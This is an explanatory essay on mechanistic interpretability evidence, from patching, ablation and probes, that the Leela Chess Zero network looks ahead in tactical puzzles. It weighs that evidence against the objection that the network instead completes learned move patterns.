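# How far the evidence for lookahead in the Leela chess network reaches beyond tactical puzzles

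## The chess network, the puzzles and the methods used to look inside it

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine, a program that takes a chess position and chooses a move. Like its forerunner AlphaZero, it combines a neural network with a tree search. The network quickly estimates which moves are promising and who is winning, and the search uses those estimates to explore how the game might continue. The full engine is one of the strongest in the world, and the network alone still plays far better than most amateurs. Its strength without search is surprising because people and hand-written programs that play at that level work out what will happen several moves ahead.

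In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network on its own, using a selected set of tactical puzzles. They reported that in these puzzles the network represents moves it would play later and uses them to choose its current move. What does this imply about the rest of chess, where most positions are not puzzles and have no single line that wins by force?

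### The network

Jenner and colleagues studied a version called T82-768x15x24h. It is a transformer, the same broad design as a language model, and its name gives most of its dimensions: internal vectors of 768 numbers, 15 layers, and 24 attention heads in each layer. They report that it has 109 million parameters. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), which studies the same network, gives about 95 million.

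Leela keeps one vector for each of the 64 squares of the board, much as a language model keeps one for each token of text. At the input, a square's vector holds the piece that stands there, some general facts such as castling rights, and a list of the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. Every layer then updates all 64 vectors. The attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information between squares. For each pair of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much one square's vector contributes to the update of the other. A single head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights in each position, and the network's 360 heads have about 1.5 million. The position goes through the fifteen layers only once before the network outputs a move.

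The policy network, the part that chooses moves, gives every legal move a probability. It computes a move's score from only two of the final vectors, those on the square the piece leaves and the target square, where it lands. This led Jenner and colleagues to guess that the network might also store later moves on their own squares. A second output, the value head, uses the same 64 vectors to estimate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

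The released network takes the seven previous positions as input along with the current one. This complicated experiments that alter a position, because an altered position has no history. Jenner and colleagues therefore retrained the network to behave the same with or without the earlier positions, and found that the retrained version matched the original on puzzles and in games against it. Sandmann and colleagues used the original network for most of their work.

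Estimates of the network's playing strength vary. Jenner and colleagues cite a bot on the chess site Lichess that uses only a policy network, slightly smaller than theirs, and that reached ratings above 2600 in fast games. Sandmann and colleagues put T82's own policy on Lichess, where it reached between 2099 and 2306 depending on the time limit, though they had it choose its first five moves partly at random. By either estimate, the network is strong by amateur standards but weaker than the best humans.

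Leela's training games come from self-play guided by Monte Carlo tree search. The search repeatedly follows possible continuations from the current position. At each step it tends to select moves that have turned out well so far and, among moves it has hardly tried, those that the policy network rated highly. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the search averages the result into the score of every move along the path. Good moves collect more visits this way, and the engine plays the most visited one. As Sandmann and colleagues describe the training, the policy learns to predict the share of visits that each possible first move collected, and the value head learns to predict the result of the game. T82 learned by imitating searches that an earlier network had guided, without running its own during training.

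Suppose a search spends nine tenths of its visits on a knight sacrifice because the sacrifice leads to mate. The training target for that move is then 0.9, but the target does not include the later moves that justify it. A network can lower its training error either by computing those moves inside its layers or by learning what positions with a winning sacrifice tend to look like. The training targets favor good tactical moves either way, so the fact that the network plays them does not show how it finds them.

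### The puzzles, and how to count the moves

Lichess generates its puzzles automatically from games people have played, using heuristics and computer analysis to find positions in which the side to move has an advantage and only one move keeps it. Each puzzle comes with its principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500, mostly by discarding those that a much weaker network could also solve.

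One puzzle from their paper illustrates nearly everything else. (A square's name gives its column, a to h, and its row, 1 to 8.) It is White's turn, and the black king is in the corner on h8 with a pawn in front of it on h7. White checks the king by moving a knight to g6, where the pawn can capture it. The white queen covers g8, so the king cannot escape there and Black has to take the knight with the pawn. The capture moves the pawn off the h-column, which leaves nothing to block White's rook when it moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The knight move is good only because the rook move follows it, since otherwise White just loses a knight.

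Chess players would call this a mate in two because White makes two moves. Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* also counts only the solver's moves, and labels a puzzle of this length "short". Researchers studying Leela count plies, where a ply is one move by one side. The first move is knight to g6, the second is the pawn's capture on g6, and the third is rook to h4, two plies after the move the network is choosing. The third move's target square is h4. The first and second moves share the target square g6, as they must whenever the opponent captures the piece that has just moved.

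Lichess starts each puzzle's move list with the opponent's mistake, so the solution is one ply shorter than the list. In *lichess puzzles*, a public copy of the database, entry 0000D lists four moves: a white queen goes to d6, a black rook goes to d8, the queen takes the rook, and a bishop takes the queen. The queen's first move is the mistake, and the other three plies are the solution. Puzzles with three-ply solutions make up just over half of all those that Lichess sorts by length, so in many puzzles the third move of the solution is also the last one recorded. Jenner and colleagues left out puzzles with shorter solutions.

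### Patching, ablation and probing

Activation patching uses two nearly identical positions, the puzzle and a copy with a small change that spoils the solution. In the running example the change is on h6, between h4 and the black king, where a pawn would block the rook's check. The researchers run the network on the altered position and save its internal vectors. Then they run it on the real puzzle, but at one layer they replace the vector on one square with the saved vector for that square, and run the remaining layers as usual. If the probability of knight to g6 drops, the original vector on that square at that layer held something that the output depended on and that differed between the two positions.

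Repeating this for every square and every layer gives a map of which squares hold important information at each layer. Some of the map follows from the architecture alone. Patching h6 must matter in the early layers, because the two inputs differ only there, and patching g6 must matter in the late layers, because the network computes the knight move's score from the vector on that square. The architecture doesn't require h4, the third move's target square, to matter in the middle layers, so the large effect that Jenner and colleagues found from patching it needs an explanation.

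How much the map reveals depends on how the board was altered. If the altered board is very different, nearly every vector changes and the map shows no clear pattern. If the change spoils the move for a simple reason, such as an enemy pawn that now guards the landing square, patching will pick out whatever part of the network detects such simple obstacles. Jenner and colleagues automated the choice using Little Demon 2, a weak chess network with only 390,000 parameters. For each puzzle they generated a few hundred altered positions by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece. They kept those that pushed Leela's probability for the correct move below 10% while barely reducing how strongly the weak network favored it, and dropped those that gave the solver a much better alternative. From the rest, they used the one that changed the weak network's output least. Patching with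 such positions picks out what Leela computes and the weak network does not, which could be lookahead or just finer patterns that a larger network has learned.

The effect of an intervention is measured in log odds. If the network gives the correct move a probability $p$, its log odds are

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p},$$

with the natural logarithm. A move at 50% has odds of 1 and log odds of 0. Lower the log odds by 1.88, which is the average effect of patching the third move's target square at layer 10, and the odds become $e^{-1.88} \approx 0.15$, for a probability of $0.15/1.15$, or about 13%. The same reduction always divides the odds by about six and a half, but what it does to the probability depends on where the move began. A move at 90% falls to about 58% and usually stays the network's first choice. A move at 99% falls only to about 94%. So a large average log-odds reduction does not mean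 that the network would have played something else in most puzzles.

Ablation needs no altered position. The researchers set part of the computation to zero and measure how much less the network favours the correct move. One target is L12H12, the twelfth attention head in layer 12. In the running example, one of this head's 4,096 attention weights controls how much information passes from h4, where the rook will land, to g6, where the knight is about to land. Jenner and colleagues zeroed that weight alone and, for comparison, zeroed the other 4,095 instead. In another experiment, they targeted heads whose attention weights follow the way a particular piece moves. In the example, they would block everything the "rook heads" carry out of h4, except to d4, where the rook comes from. The network can then still represent the rook's move to h4, but these heads can no longer pass on what a rook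 on h4 would attack, which here is the king.

Almost any network performs worse if it is damaged enough, so an ablation is hard to interpret without a comparison. Here, the ablation at h4 in the rook heads is compared with the same ablation in heads for other piece types and at a random square. If only the original ablation does serious harm, the harm is related to both rooks and h4.

Patching and ablation show that the network's output depends on the information stored on a square, but not what that information is, so it may still have nothing to do with looking ahead. Replying to Jenner (2024), a blog post also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a commenter called p.b. pointed out that a network which had learned the whole knight sacrifice as one pattern would also need information about whether h4 was available to the rook, and would also perform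 worse without it. In *38.3*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024), Jenner acknowledged that it takes some interpretation to connect the interventions with lookahead at all, though he thought them more robust than the probes.

A probe has the opposite strength. It is a small model, trained separately, that tries to read a given fact out of the network's vectors, and here the fact is the third move itself. The probe takes the target square of the first move, compares the vector there with the vector on every square of the board, and gives each square a probability of being the third move's target:

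$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right).$$

Here $h_y$ is the vector on square $y$, and $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the target squares of the first and third moves. The learned matrices $U$ and $V$ each compress 768 numbers to 32, $c$ is a learned constant, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. Jenner and colleagues copied this form from how an attention head computes its weights. In the example, the probe starts from g6 and should pick out h4. A companion probe then starts from h4 and should pick out d4, the square the rook comes from. Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest.

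If the probe succeeds, the third move can be recovered from the vectors, but the network may not use it. The probe might also compute the move from the layout of the pieces. To check for this, Jenner and colleagues trained the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights, which receives the same board but has learned no chess. Jenner told Filan that with the probe alone he would have been "pretty worried" about any mechanistic claim.

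One way to connect the two kinds of evidence would be to find the direction in the vectors that encodes a future move and change it. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction often hurts the network's play, but so do arbitrary changes of similar size. The team also had no result in which adding such a direction made the network switch to a different move. The interventions therefore show that the network uses information on the right square, but not that this information is the future move the probe identifies.

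### Lookahead and search

Jenner uses "lookahead" in a deliberately weak sense. The network looks ahead if it represents specific moves it is likely to make later and uses them to choose the current one. A general tendency to attack the king would not count, because it involves no particular move. A future move that researchers can read from the network's vectors but that doesn't affect its output would not count either. Jenner told Filan that the team had originally hoped to find a clear search tree, and that they settled on the broader definition mainly because it was what they could show the network doing.

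The definition of lookahead does not specify an algorithm. In the running example, the network might start from the mate on h4 and work back to the knight move that makes it possible, or it might start from the knight move and work forward to its consequences. Both count as lookahead, and Jenner's experiments do not distinguish between them.

Search, as Jenner's post uses the term, requires more than lookahead, because the network must compare several possible lines of play before it chooses a move. In the example, it would have to compare the line that begins with the knight sacrifice with one that begins with, say, a quiet queen move, and prefer the sacrifice because of where each line leads. The post also describes an intermediate case, in which a network could follow one promising line and, if it turned out badly, fall back on a safe-looking move without examining where that move leads.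 That would be lookahead, but arguably not search.

Every experiment in the 2024 paper uses puzzles with a single clearly best line, so none tests whether Leela compares lines. Jenner writes in his post that he strongly suspects it sometimes does, but his evidence is anecdotal and the team could not turn it into a systematic experiment. In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Cruz (2025) later reported evidence that the network considers more than one possible sequence of moves.

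## The case that the network looks ahead

If Leela stores information about later moves in its activations for the squares where those moves end, corrupting those activations should worsen its choice of first move, even though no piece will reach those squares for another two plies. Jenner and colleagues tested this prediction with activation patching on the filtered puzzle set. They then looked for attention heads that use the stored information, and trained a probe to predict the later move from the network's activations.

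### The third move's target square

Averaged over all the puzzles, the patching effects follow the same pattern as in the knight sacrifice example, with the third move's target square standing out in the middle layers. Patching that square at layer 10 reduces the log odds by an average of 1.88, with a margin of error of 0.04.

The effects of patching other squares give a baseline for judging the 1.88. Jenner and colleagues excluded the three squares they expected to matter (the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves) and patched each of the other 61 separately. For each puzzle they kept only the largest of the 61 effects, then averaged these maxima over all puzzles. At layer 10 the average is 0.55 ± 0.01, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 37%.

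This comparison is deliberately biased against the third move. The puzzle's recorded solution fixes that move's target square before any patching, while the rival square is chosen afterwards in each puzzle for having the largest effect. Suppose only one of these 62 squares mattered in each puzzle, patching it lowered the log odds by 2, and it was unrelated to the third move. The third move's target would be that square in about one puzzle in 62, so its average effect would be about 0.03, while the average effect of the rival squares would be close to 2. Jenner and colleagues instead found that the third move's target had a much larger average effect than the rival squares.

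The comparison also covers squares that matter for ordinary reasons, such as one next to the enemy king or one where an important defender stands. Any such square counts toward the 0.55 if patching it does more harm than patching the other sixty. Jenner told Filan that he therefore thought it unlikely that the third move's target squares merely happen to be important ones. In his view, they stand out because the network is going to move a piece there. But comparing against the maximum doesn't rule out every other explanation. The third move's target is often the square where the tactic succeeds or fails, and a network that had learned the tactic as a pattern would need to check it too.

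Jenner and colleagues repeated their interventions, measuring the value head's log odds of a win instead of the log odds of the correct move, and found similar results. This shows that the information on these squares affects the network's estimate of who is winning as well as its choice of move. It is not an independent confirmation, because both outputs depend on the same fifteen layers.

### A head that links the third move to the first

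By layer 10, the vector on h4 in the running example holds information that the choice of knight to g6 depends on. That information still has to reach either the knight's starting square or g6, so Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each head in turn to find the one that carries it there. Patching L12H12 had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

Vasil Georgiev, a co-author, had noticed this head in exploratory work and conjectured that it moves information from the third move's target square to the first's. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of the head's 4,096 attention weights links these two squares in that direction. If the largest weight fell on a random pair of squares, it would be this pair in one puzzle out of 4,096. That baseline is too low, because a head probably puts more weight on squares where something is happening, but a fair baseline would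 have to be more than a thousand times higher to account for the result.

A large weight shows where a head takes its information from, but the network may not need that information. When Jenner and colleagues zeroed this weight, though, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. If L12H12 had several other functions that mattered in these puzzles, removing them all should have had a larger effect than removing this connection. Jenner told Filan that switching off a random other head entirely also has only a very small effect.

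L12H12's position in the network fits the patching results. The third move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's target square dominates after layer 12. L12H12 is in the layer where this change happens, and it connects the two squares. Jenner and colleagues say the head moves information "backward in time" because the information goes from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one. The phrase is figurative, since the network receives only one position and none of these moves has been played.

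In most puzzles, setting that single weight to zero has an effect below the 1.5 threshold. Other heads may carry the same information and compensate, and the researchers acknowledge that L12H12 may not be the only head involved. It is also possible that in many puzzles the network does not depend on this information at all. The ablation cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it gives good evidence for the connection in roughly a tenth of the puzzles and much weaker evidence in the rest. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* later confirmed that the head matters mainly when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed.

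The attention head L12H12 is about as important for the value head as for the policy network. Ablating it lowers the log odds of a win by 0.49. The value head depends even more on another attention head, L14H3, whose role nobody has explained.

### What the piece could do once it lands

A rook on h4 is useful to White only because of what it attacks from there. If the network considers the move, some part of it should compute the consequences. Jenner and colleagues' candidates for that part were attention heads that follow the moves of one type of piece, which they call piece movement heads. By looking through attention weights in random positions, they identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, for a total of 78 of the network's 360 heads. These heads appear at all depths of the network.

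The researchers left out kings, pawns and queens for practical reasons. The puzzles contain too few king moves to study. Pawns capture differently from how they move, and separate heads seem to handle the two. The network has at most a handful of queen heads, and the researchers suspect that it handles queens by combining its rook and bishop heads.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes the same kind of head in related Leela networks. Most heads in those networks represent how a particular piece moves, even when that piece is no longer on the board. This makes them well suited to judging a move that has not happened yet. A rook head, for example, connects h4 to the squares a rook could reach from there, whether or not a rook stands on h4. Because this connection also exists in positions where no rook will ever go to h4, it is evidence of lookahead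 only if the network is shown to depend on it when a rook is about to move there.

Jenner and colleagues tested for that dependence by blocking the information that the matching heads carry from the third move's target square, as in the example of the rook heads at h4. They used only puzzles whose recorded line continues after the third move, so that something was left to work out. The knight sacrifice illustrates the design but would not qualify, because its line ends in checkmate on the third move.

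In 60% of these longer puzzles, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. That is far more often than for the single weight in L12H12, but this intervention is also much larger. When the third move is a rook move, it blocks 63 connections in each of 29 rook heads, removing about 1,800 weights. The two control ablations are a better comparison. Blocking the same square in the heads for other pieces had little effect, as did blocking a random square in the original heads. The harm therefore comes from cutting off the consequences of this piece on this square, rather than from a general need to know what is on the square or to use the rook heads whenever rooks are active.

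The random square is an easier comparison than the one Jenner and colleagues used for patching. Most squares play no part in any given tactic, and the researchers did not report the effect of blocking the most important of the other squares. The heads must also have many ordinary functions, such as registering what each piece attacks now, and the researchers think many of the heads serve simpler functions unrelated to looking ahead. The dependence on both piece and square is still hard to explain by such functions, because in these positions the piece has not yet reached the square.

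### Reading the third move from the vectors

None of these interventions identifies what the vector on the third move's target square contains. For that, Jenner and colleagues trained the probe, and they took its design from L12H12. Like any attention head, L12H12 gives each pair of squares a score before turning the scores into weights. For the first and third moves' target squares, the main part of that score has the form

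$$h_{t_3}^\top M\, h_{t_1},$$

where $h_{t_1}$ and $h_{t_3}$ are the vectors on those squares after layer 11 and $M$ is a matrix built from the head's own learned weights. Since the score is so often highest for the right square, one could use it directly to predict where the third move will land. But training never rewarded the head for predicting moves, so the researchers kept the form and learned new matrices, $U$ and $V$, in place of $M$.

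The companion probe, which finds where the piece making the third move comes from, has the same form with learned values of its own:

$$\Pr(s_3 = y \mid t_3) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U'^\top V' h_{t_3} + c'\right).$$

Here $s_3$ is the square the piece leaves. Jenner and colleagues trained the two probes separately, giving the companion probe the true landing square. In testing, the companion probe uses the landing square predicted by the first probe, so the first probe's mistakes carry over.

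The first probe is right in 92% (±1 percentage point) of the test puzzles when it reads the vectors after layer 12. The same probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights is right in 15%. The 92% covers only the landing square of the third move, although Jenner and colleagues describe it as accuracy at predicting the move. The probe can be this accurate only because of how they chose the puzzles. When the opponent has several good replies, the third move depends on which one the opponent plays, so no probe could reliably predict it from the starting position.

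Guessing among 64 squares would succeed less than 2% of the time, so the probe's 15% accuracy with random weights shows that it can sometimes find the third move from the layout of the pieces and the first move's target square. The rise to 92% with trained weights must come from what the network has learned. But the trained vectors presumably contain many other useful facts, such as which pieces attack which squares, and the probe might compute the third move from those, so its accuracy does not show that the network has already worked out that move.

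Two features of the result make this less likely. First, the probe is very simple. It scores each candidate square using only the vector there and the vector on the starting square, so it cannot analyze the whole board. Second, accuracy mostly rises through layer 12. The position is the same at every layer, so the later vectors must contain information about the third move that the earlier ones lack, or the same information in a form that is easier to read.

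The probe also leaves out part of what L12H12 uses. Leela's heads compare pairs of squares and add to their scores the output of a small subnetwork called smolgen, which takes the vectors on all 64 squares as input. Jenner and colleagues' probe has no such component and still reached 92%. The details of its training, including the choice to compress each vector to 32 numbers, made little difference.

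### Why the results are hard to explain otherwise

Each experiment has a weak point on its own. The patching results depend on the altered positions, so a quirk in how the weak network selected those positions could distort the results. The attention ablations and the probe use no altered positions, so they avoid this problem. An ablation might do harm because it pushes the network into a state that never occurred in training, but that would not explain why ablations at least as large elsewhere do so little. The probe might have worked out the third move by itself, but that would not explain why the network's output depends on the square the probe picks.

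The experiments also agree on details. In the running example, they all point to h4, an empty square that is not the target of the network's next move. The vector there influences the choice of the knight move, L12H12 passes information from there to g6, and the probe, starting from g6, should identify h4 as the third move's target. In puzzles with longer lines, the heads that matter at the corresponding square are those for the piece that will move there. The important square and the piece whose heads matter vary between puzzles, and the future move determines both. Any other explanation has to account for this. Jenner told Filan that without lookahead the effects seemed "pretty inexplicable" to him and his colleagues, although it is tricky to be sure no alternative exists.

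In the comments on Jenner's post, he also argued that some of the evidence points toward general mechanisms for considering future moves, shared across a broad range of positions. He gave the attention heads as the main support. If the network stored a separate rule for every tactic it had met, there would be no reason to expect one head to carry the crucial information in many different puzzles. He called the case from the probe more arguable. The commenter p.b. disagreed, replying that a network that recognizes patterns could also build them from general circuits.

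Jenner and colleagues became slightly more cautious in their claims. In the first version of their paper, from June 2024, they called the findings "an existence proof" of learned lookahead. In the NeurIPS conference version later that year, they wrote of "clear evidence". In both versions, they concluded that some form of lookahead plays an important role in many tactically complex positions.

An outside team, Sandmann and colleagues, has since repeated the patching, ablations and probing on a separate set of puzzles that the network solves in its middle layers but then gets wrong. They found the same patterns, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects.

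### Where the effects are weak or missing

The effects vary widely from puzzle to puzzle, which the mean reduction of 1.88 does not show. Jenner told Filan that they tend to be large where there are any, but are not consistent. In the affected puzzles, a small intervention often lowers the probability of the correct move from 50% or 60% to something like 10%. In some others it has no effect, even though these puzzles passed the filter.

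The team looked at some of the unaffected puzzles by hand. Jenner said that in many cases the lack of an effect seemed reasonable and that they could explain each one away, but conceded that this perhaps should not convince readers. He called it one of the big reasons to be skeptical. He is right to worry, because researchers can easily find explanations after seeing a result. A better test would be to predict, from the position alone, which puzzles will show no effect.

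Jenner guesses that some lookahead probably goes on in every position, because a neural network would have a hard time switching off a whole circuit when it isn't needed. In positions where simpler heuristics already settle the move, the network would then get the answer right even with its lookahead disrupted. This may well be true, but if lookahead can be present without any measurable effect, then puzzles where disrupting it has no effect are not evidence for or against it.

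A more specific gap in the evidence concerns the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues found that the second move's target square had no effect comparable to the third's, even though a player who calculates the knight sacrifice has to include the pawn's capture on g6, which opens the column for the rook. The example can't show this difference because its first two moves land on the same square, as they do in most of the filtered puzzles. The researchers also checked the puzzles in which the two squares differ, and the second move's target still had no comparable effect. In L12H12, zeroing the connection from the third move's target square to the second's did even less in those puzzles than zeroing the connection to the first's.

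They offer two possible reasons. The opponent's reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, so the network may not need to do much with it. Or patching may miss the reply's role, because it only registers interventions that make the correct move look worse. If the network lost track of the pawn capturing the knight, the knight move would look no worse, since White would seem to keep the knight. In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Cruz found that probes can recover some information about the second move even though patching its square has no significant direct effect, which suggests that the network represents the reply somewhere. Jenner's post also mentions a head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, though the team never studied it systematically.

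For both the first and third moves, the patching effects appear almost entirely on the target squares, rather than on the squares the pieces leave. One might expect a future move to leave traces on both, because Leela's policy network uses both squares to compute a move's score. Jenner and colleagues say they do not know for certain why the effects are concentrated on the target squares.

### The limitations the authors state

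One of the four main limitations that Jenner and colleagues name is that chess may favor lookahead unusually strongly, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of network, such as language models. Chess was also convenient to study because, as Jenner points out in the comments on his post, its states and moves are clearly defined, and engines much stronger than the network can supply the correct reason for a move. The team therefore knew which future move to look for in each puzzle, knowledge that researchers would lack for most other systems.

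Another limitation is that the researchers picked unusually complex puzzles because these were more likely to call for lookahead. They do not claim that Leela uses lookahead everywhere, and they note that even human players can judge many positions without calculating. Jenner's impression is that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions.

The experiments also follow a single line of play, so they do not show that the network compares alternatives. Jenner described to Filan an informal attempt to go further, whose result is not in the paper. The team set up a few puzzles in which two different first moves led to checkmate. The network still evaluated the position as winning when they intervened on one of the two, but when they intervened on both, the evaluation fell by more than the separate effects would suggest, as if either route had been enough.

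Finally, Jenner and colleagues cannot describe how the network would carry out its lookahead. They expect that many heads they did not identify also take part, without specializing in one type of piece. Jenner writes in his post that he had assumed finding evidence of search would depend on understanding the network. He was surprised that it was fairly easy to find evidence of lookahead while understanding very little of the algorithm. The researchers acknowledge that a precise description of the algorithm would provide additional evidence that the network looks ahead at all.

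## The case that the network completes learned move patterns

A practiced chess player can find the knight sacrifice at a glance. The commenter who raised the objection about the rook's square under Jenner's post, p.b., would play it instantly in a blitz game, where each side has only a few minutes. The player has to check that the conditions hold, for instance that the rook can reach h4, but doesn't have to picture the positions that follow.

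According to p.b., the Leela network has learned a great many multi-move patterns, and it finds tactics roughly by matching the position to one of them and playing the first move of the sequence. What Jenner and colleagues found on the third move's target square would then be one of the conditions for a match.

### How training would build a pattern

In the comment *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, p.b. shows how such a pattern could develop. At first the network might learn only that knight to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h-column. This rule fails when Black has a bishop on d2, which can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check, or a knight on g2, which can capture the rook on h4.

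Leela's training could supply these exceptions one at a time. Suppose the network gives knight to g6 a probability of 0.8 in a position with the bishop on d2. The tree search that produced the training target has already followed the line, found the block and spent few visits on the sacrifice, so the target might be 0.02. Training then lowers the network's probability for the knight move in that position and in others that look similar to the network. After enough of these positions, the network has learned the bishop's retreat as an exception to the pattern, using only the results of the search and without calculating the line itself.

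p.b. uses "lookahead" to mean a general algorithm that follows the moves the network would predict and assesses the positions they lead to. Such an algorithm would reject the sacrifice even if no bishop had ever blocked this mate in training, because it would reach the position after the rook's check and find the block there.

On the rival account, the network can still be more than a giant table of memorized positions. According to p.b., it certainly has general circuits, such as ones that compute whether a piece on one square can reach another. One of them could detect that the bishop on d2 can go to h6. But if the network's training included no case where a block on h6 spoiled the mate, nothing in the network connects that fact to the knight move.

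### The argument and its weak premise

The argument starts from the premise that a network needs more data to learn to recognize patterns than to learn a general algorithm. A general algorithm can handle positions unlike any in its training, but a recognizer can learn each exception only from examples. p.b. expects that a recognizer couldn't find a tactic that the developers had removed from its training data.

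The other premise is that patching or probing will find the information the right answer depends on whichever mechanism produced it, because the network solves these puzzles and so must have processed that information. The two accounts differ, in p.b.'s words, in "how it got there". From this p.b. concludes that the methods Jenner and colleagues used cannot distinguish lookahead from pattern recognition even in principle.

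A recognizer with general circuits can reuse them and needs fewer examples of each tactic, so the difference in data needs is a matter of degree. The argument depends mostly on its premise about the experiments, which is only partly right. A network that gets the answer right must hold the relevant information somewhere, but Jenner and colleagues also found which squares hold it, which head carries it and which other heads it depends on. The pattern account has to explain these details as well, because they can't be inferred from the network's being right.

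The phrase "even in principle" is also too strong. Researchers could use the same tools to look for something that only one of the accounts predicts, such as a representation of the board as it will stand after the pawn captures on g6. The objection applies to the experiments Jenner and colleagues ran, not to patching and probing in general.

### What pattern completion makes of each finding

p.b.'s objection about the rook's square already covers the patching effect on h4. The patched vector comes from a position where a pawn on h6 blocks the check, so a condition of the pattern fails and the knight move loses probability.

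Pattern recognition may still explain why patching h4 has a much larger effect than patching any other square, even though the pattern also depends on the king's position and the queen's control of g8. Patching detects only what differs between the puzzle and the altered position. A pawn on h6 does not affect whether the queen covers g8, so patching g8 should have little effect, however much the network relies on it. When the alteration spoils the third move, as it does here, patching should have a large effect somewhere connected with that move even if the network is only recognizing a pattern.

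Neither the lookahead account nor the pattern account firmly predicts that the third move's target square will be important. A network that recognizes patterns could just as well gather the relevant information on the black king's square. Jenner and colleagues had a reason to expect the network to represent future moves on those moves' own squares, but it applies equally to a network that recognizes patterns. Jenner's post also describes the importance of the third move's target square as a surprise. The patching result alone therefore does little to decide between the accounts.

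Pattern completion would also easily explain L12H12, because a network that completes learned patterns needs a head to carry information about h4 to the knight's move as much as a network that looks ahead does.

The same head performs this role often, which strains the pattern explanation and was Jenner's main argument for shared mechanisms. p.b. fairly replies that patterns can share general circuits, but this weakens the pattern explanation, because stored patterns explain less of the network's behavior as shared circuits explain more of it.

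The L12H12 result does not hold in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, which helps the case that the network completes learned patterns. In these puzzles, zeroing the connection from the third move's target to the first's does less harm than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights, whereas overall it does more. Jenner and colleagues think the head may have a different function in these puzzles, and that some of the components they found may be specialized for sacrifices.

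One attention head matters mainly when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed. Such a head would be useful for completing learned patterns in which a player gives up a piece on one square and then attacks on another, but it has no obvious use in a general procedure for following a line of play. This is weak evidence for learned patterns, because a network could also build lookahead out of many specialized parts.

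The finding about the piece movement heads is the hardest to explain as pattern completion. After the ablation, the network could still register the third move itself but not what the piece would attack afterwards, and this seriously harmed its performance in most of the longer puzzles.

Suppose a simple recognizer has learned that a certain arrangement of pieces wins by a knight sacrifice followed by a rook move. It has to check that the rook can make the move, but it does not need to work out what the rook attacks afterwards, since the pattern already implies that the attack succeeds.

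p.b. and Jenner do not discuss this experiment in their exchange, but the pattern-completion view has a possible reply. A refined pattern also has conditions about consequences. For example, the exception for the bishop on d2 concerns the squares between the rook on h4 and the king. Heads that follow rook moves would naturally collect such conditions, and heads for other pieces would help little, which fits the controls. The rook heads also resemble the general circuits that p.b. accepts.

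This reply preserves the pattern account, but the recognizer must now do much more than notice a familiar arrangement. It computes what a piece would attack from a square it has not reached, and its choice of first move depends on the result. Jenner told Filan that some of the interventions block information in ways the team thinks correspond to the network's ability to consider a future checkmate. On the pattern account, they block information about whether the conditions for that checkmate are met. In p.b.'s examples, the two descriptions refer to much the same information.

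The probe result is easier to explain as pattern completion. Once the network has matched a position to a pattern, it has in effect identified the whole sequence, including the square where the third move lands. If the vectors contain any information about which pattern matched, the probe may be able to recover h4 from it. The probe's accuracy would rise through the layers as the match became clearer.

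A single probe works for many kinds of tactic, though it has only about 49,000 learned parameters and applies the same ones to every puzzle. If the network encoded the third move differently for each pattern, a probe that small would be unlikely to read nearly all of them, so the vectors seem to mark the third move in a common format. But the researchers split the data by puzzle rather than by kind of tactic, so the common tactics presumably appear in both the training and test sets. The probe's success is therefore not evidence that the format extends to tactics that are new to the network.

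The opponent's reply showed no effect under patching. This is some evidence that the network completes learned patterns, because a stored pattern can leave out a reply that is always the same. The evidence is weak, though, because patching may miss the reply's role.

### Whether a recognizer already looks ahead

Pattern completion and lookahead may not be rival accounts. By p.b.'s own description, a recognizer has to represent where pieces will go later, and its choice of move depends on this. It would then satisfy Jenner's weak definition of lookahead, and pattern completion would be one form of lookahead.

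The fact that a rook could land safely on h4 is about the present board, and it remains true even if White never considers the sacrifice. A network that recognizes patterns might rely on many facts like this, and depend heavily on the vector on h4, without representing any move as one it is going to make.

A rook can usually move to several squares, and the probe has to identify the one where a piece will actually land two plies later. It could hardly do this so reliably if Leela's vectors encoded only which squares were available. If patching disturbs the same information that the probe reads, which is likely but unproven, then Leela meets Jenner's definition of lookahead even if it is completing learned move patterns.

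So the objection succeeds against p.b.'s suggestion that the network may not look ahead at all, provided that "look ahead" has Jenner's meaning. But that definition is so weak that a large stock of refined patterns could meet it and still be a collection of heuristics. Meeting it therefore doesn't answer the question Jenner and colleagues ask at the start of their paper, which is whether networks learn algorithms such as lookahead or rely purely on collections of simple heuristics.

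This is close to the complaint in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, which p.b. posted in September 2024. In the post, p.b. calls the term "look-ahead" fuzzy, but takes the paper as clearly meant to show that the network implements an algorithm and a form of reasoning. That reading is fair to the paper's introduction but less fair to its conclusion, where the researchers admit that they do not understand the algorithms Leela has learned well.

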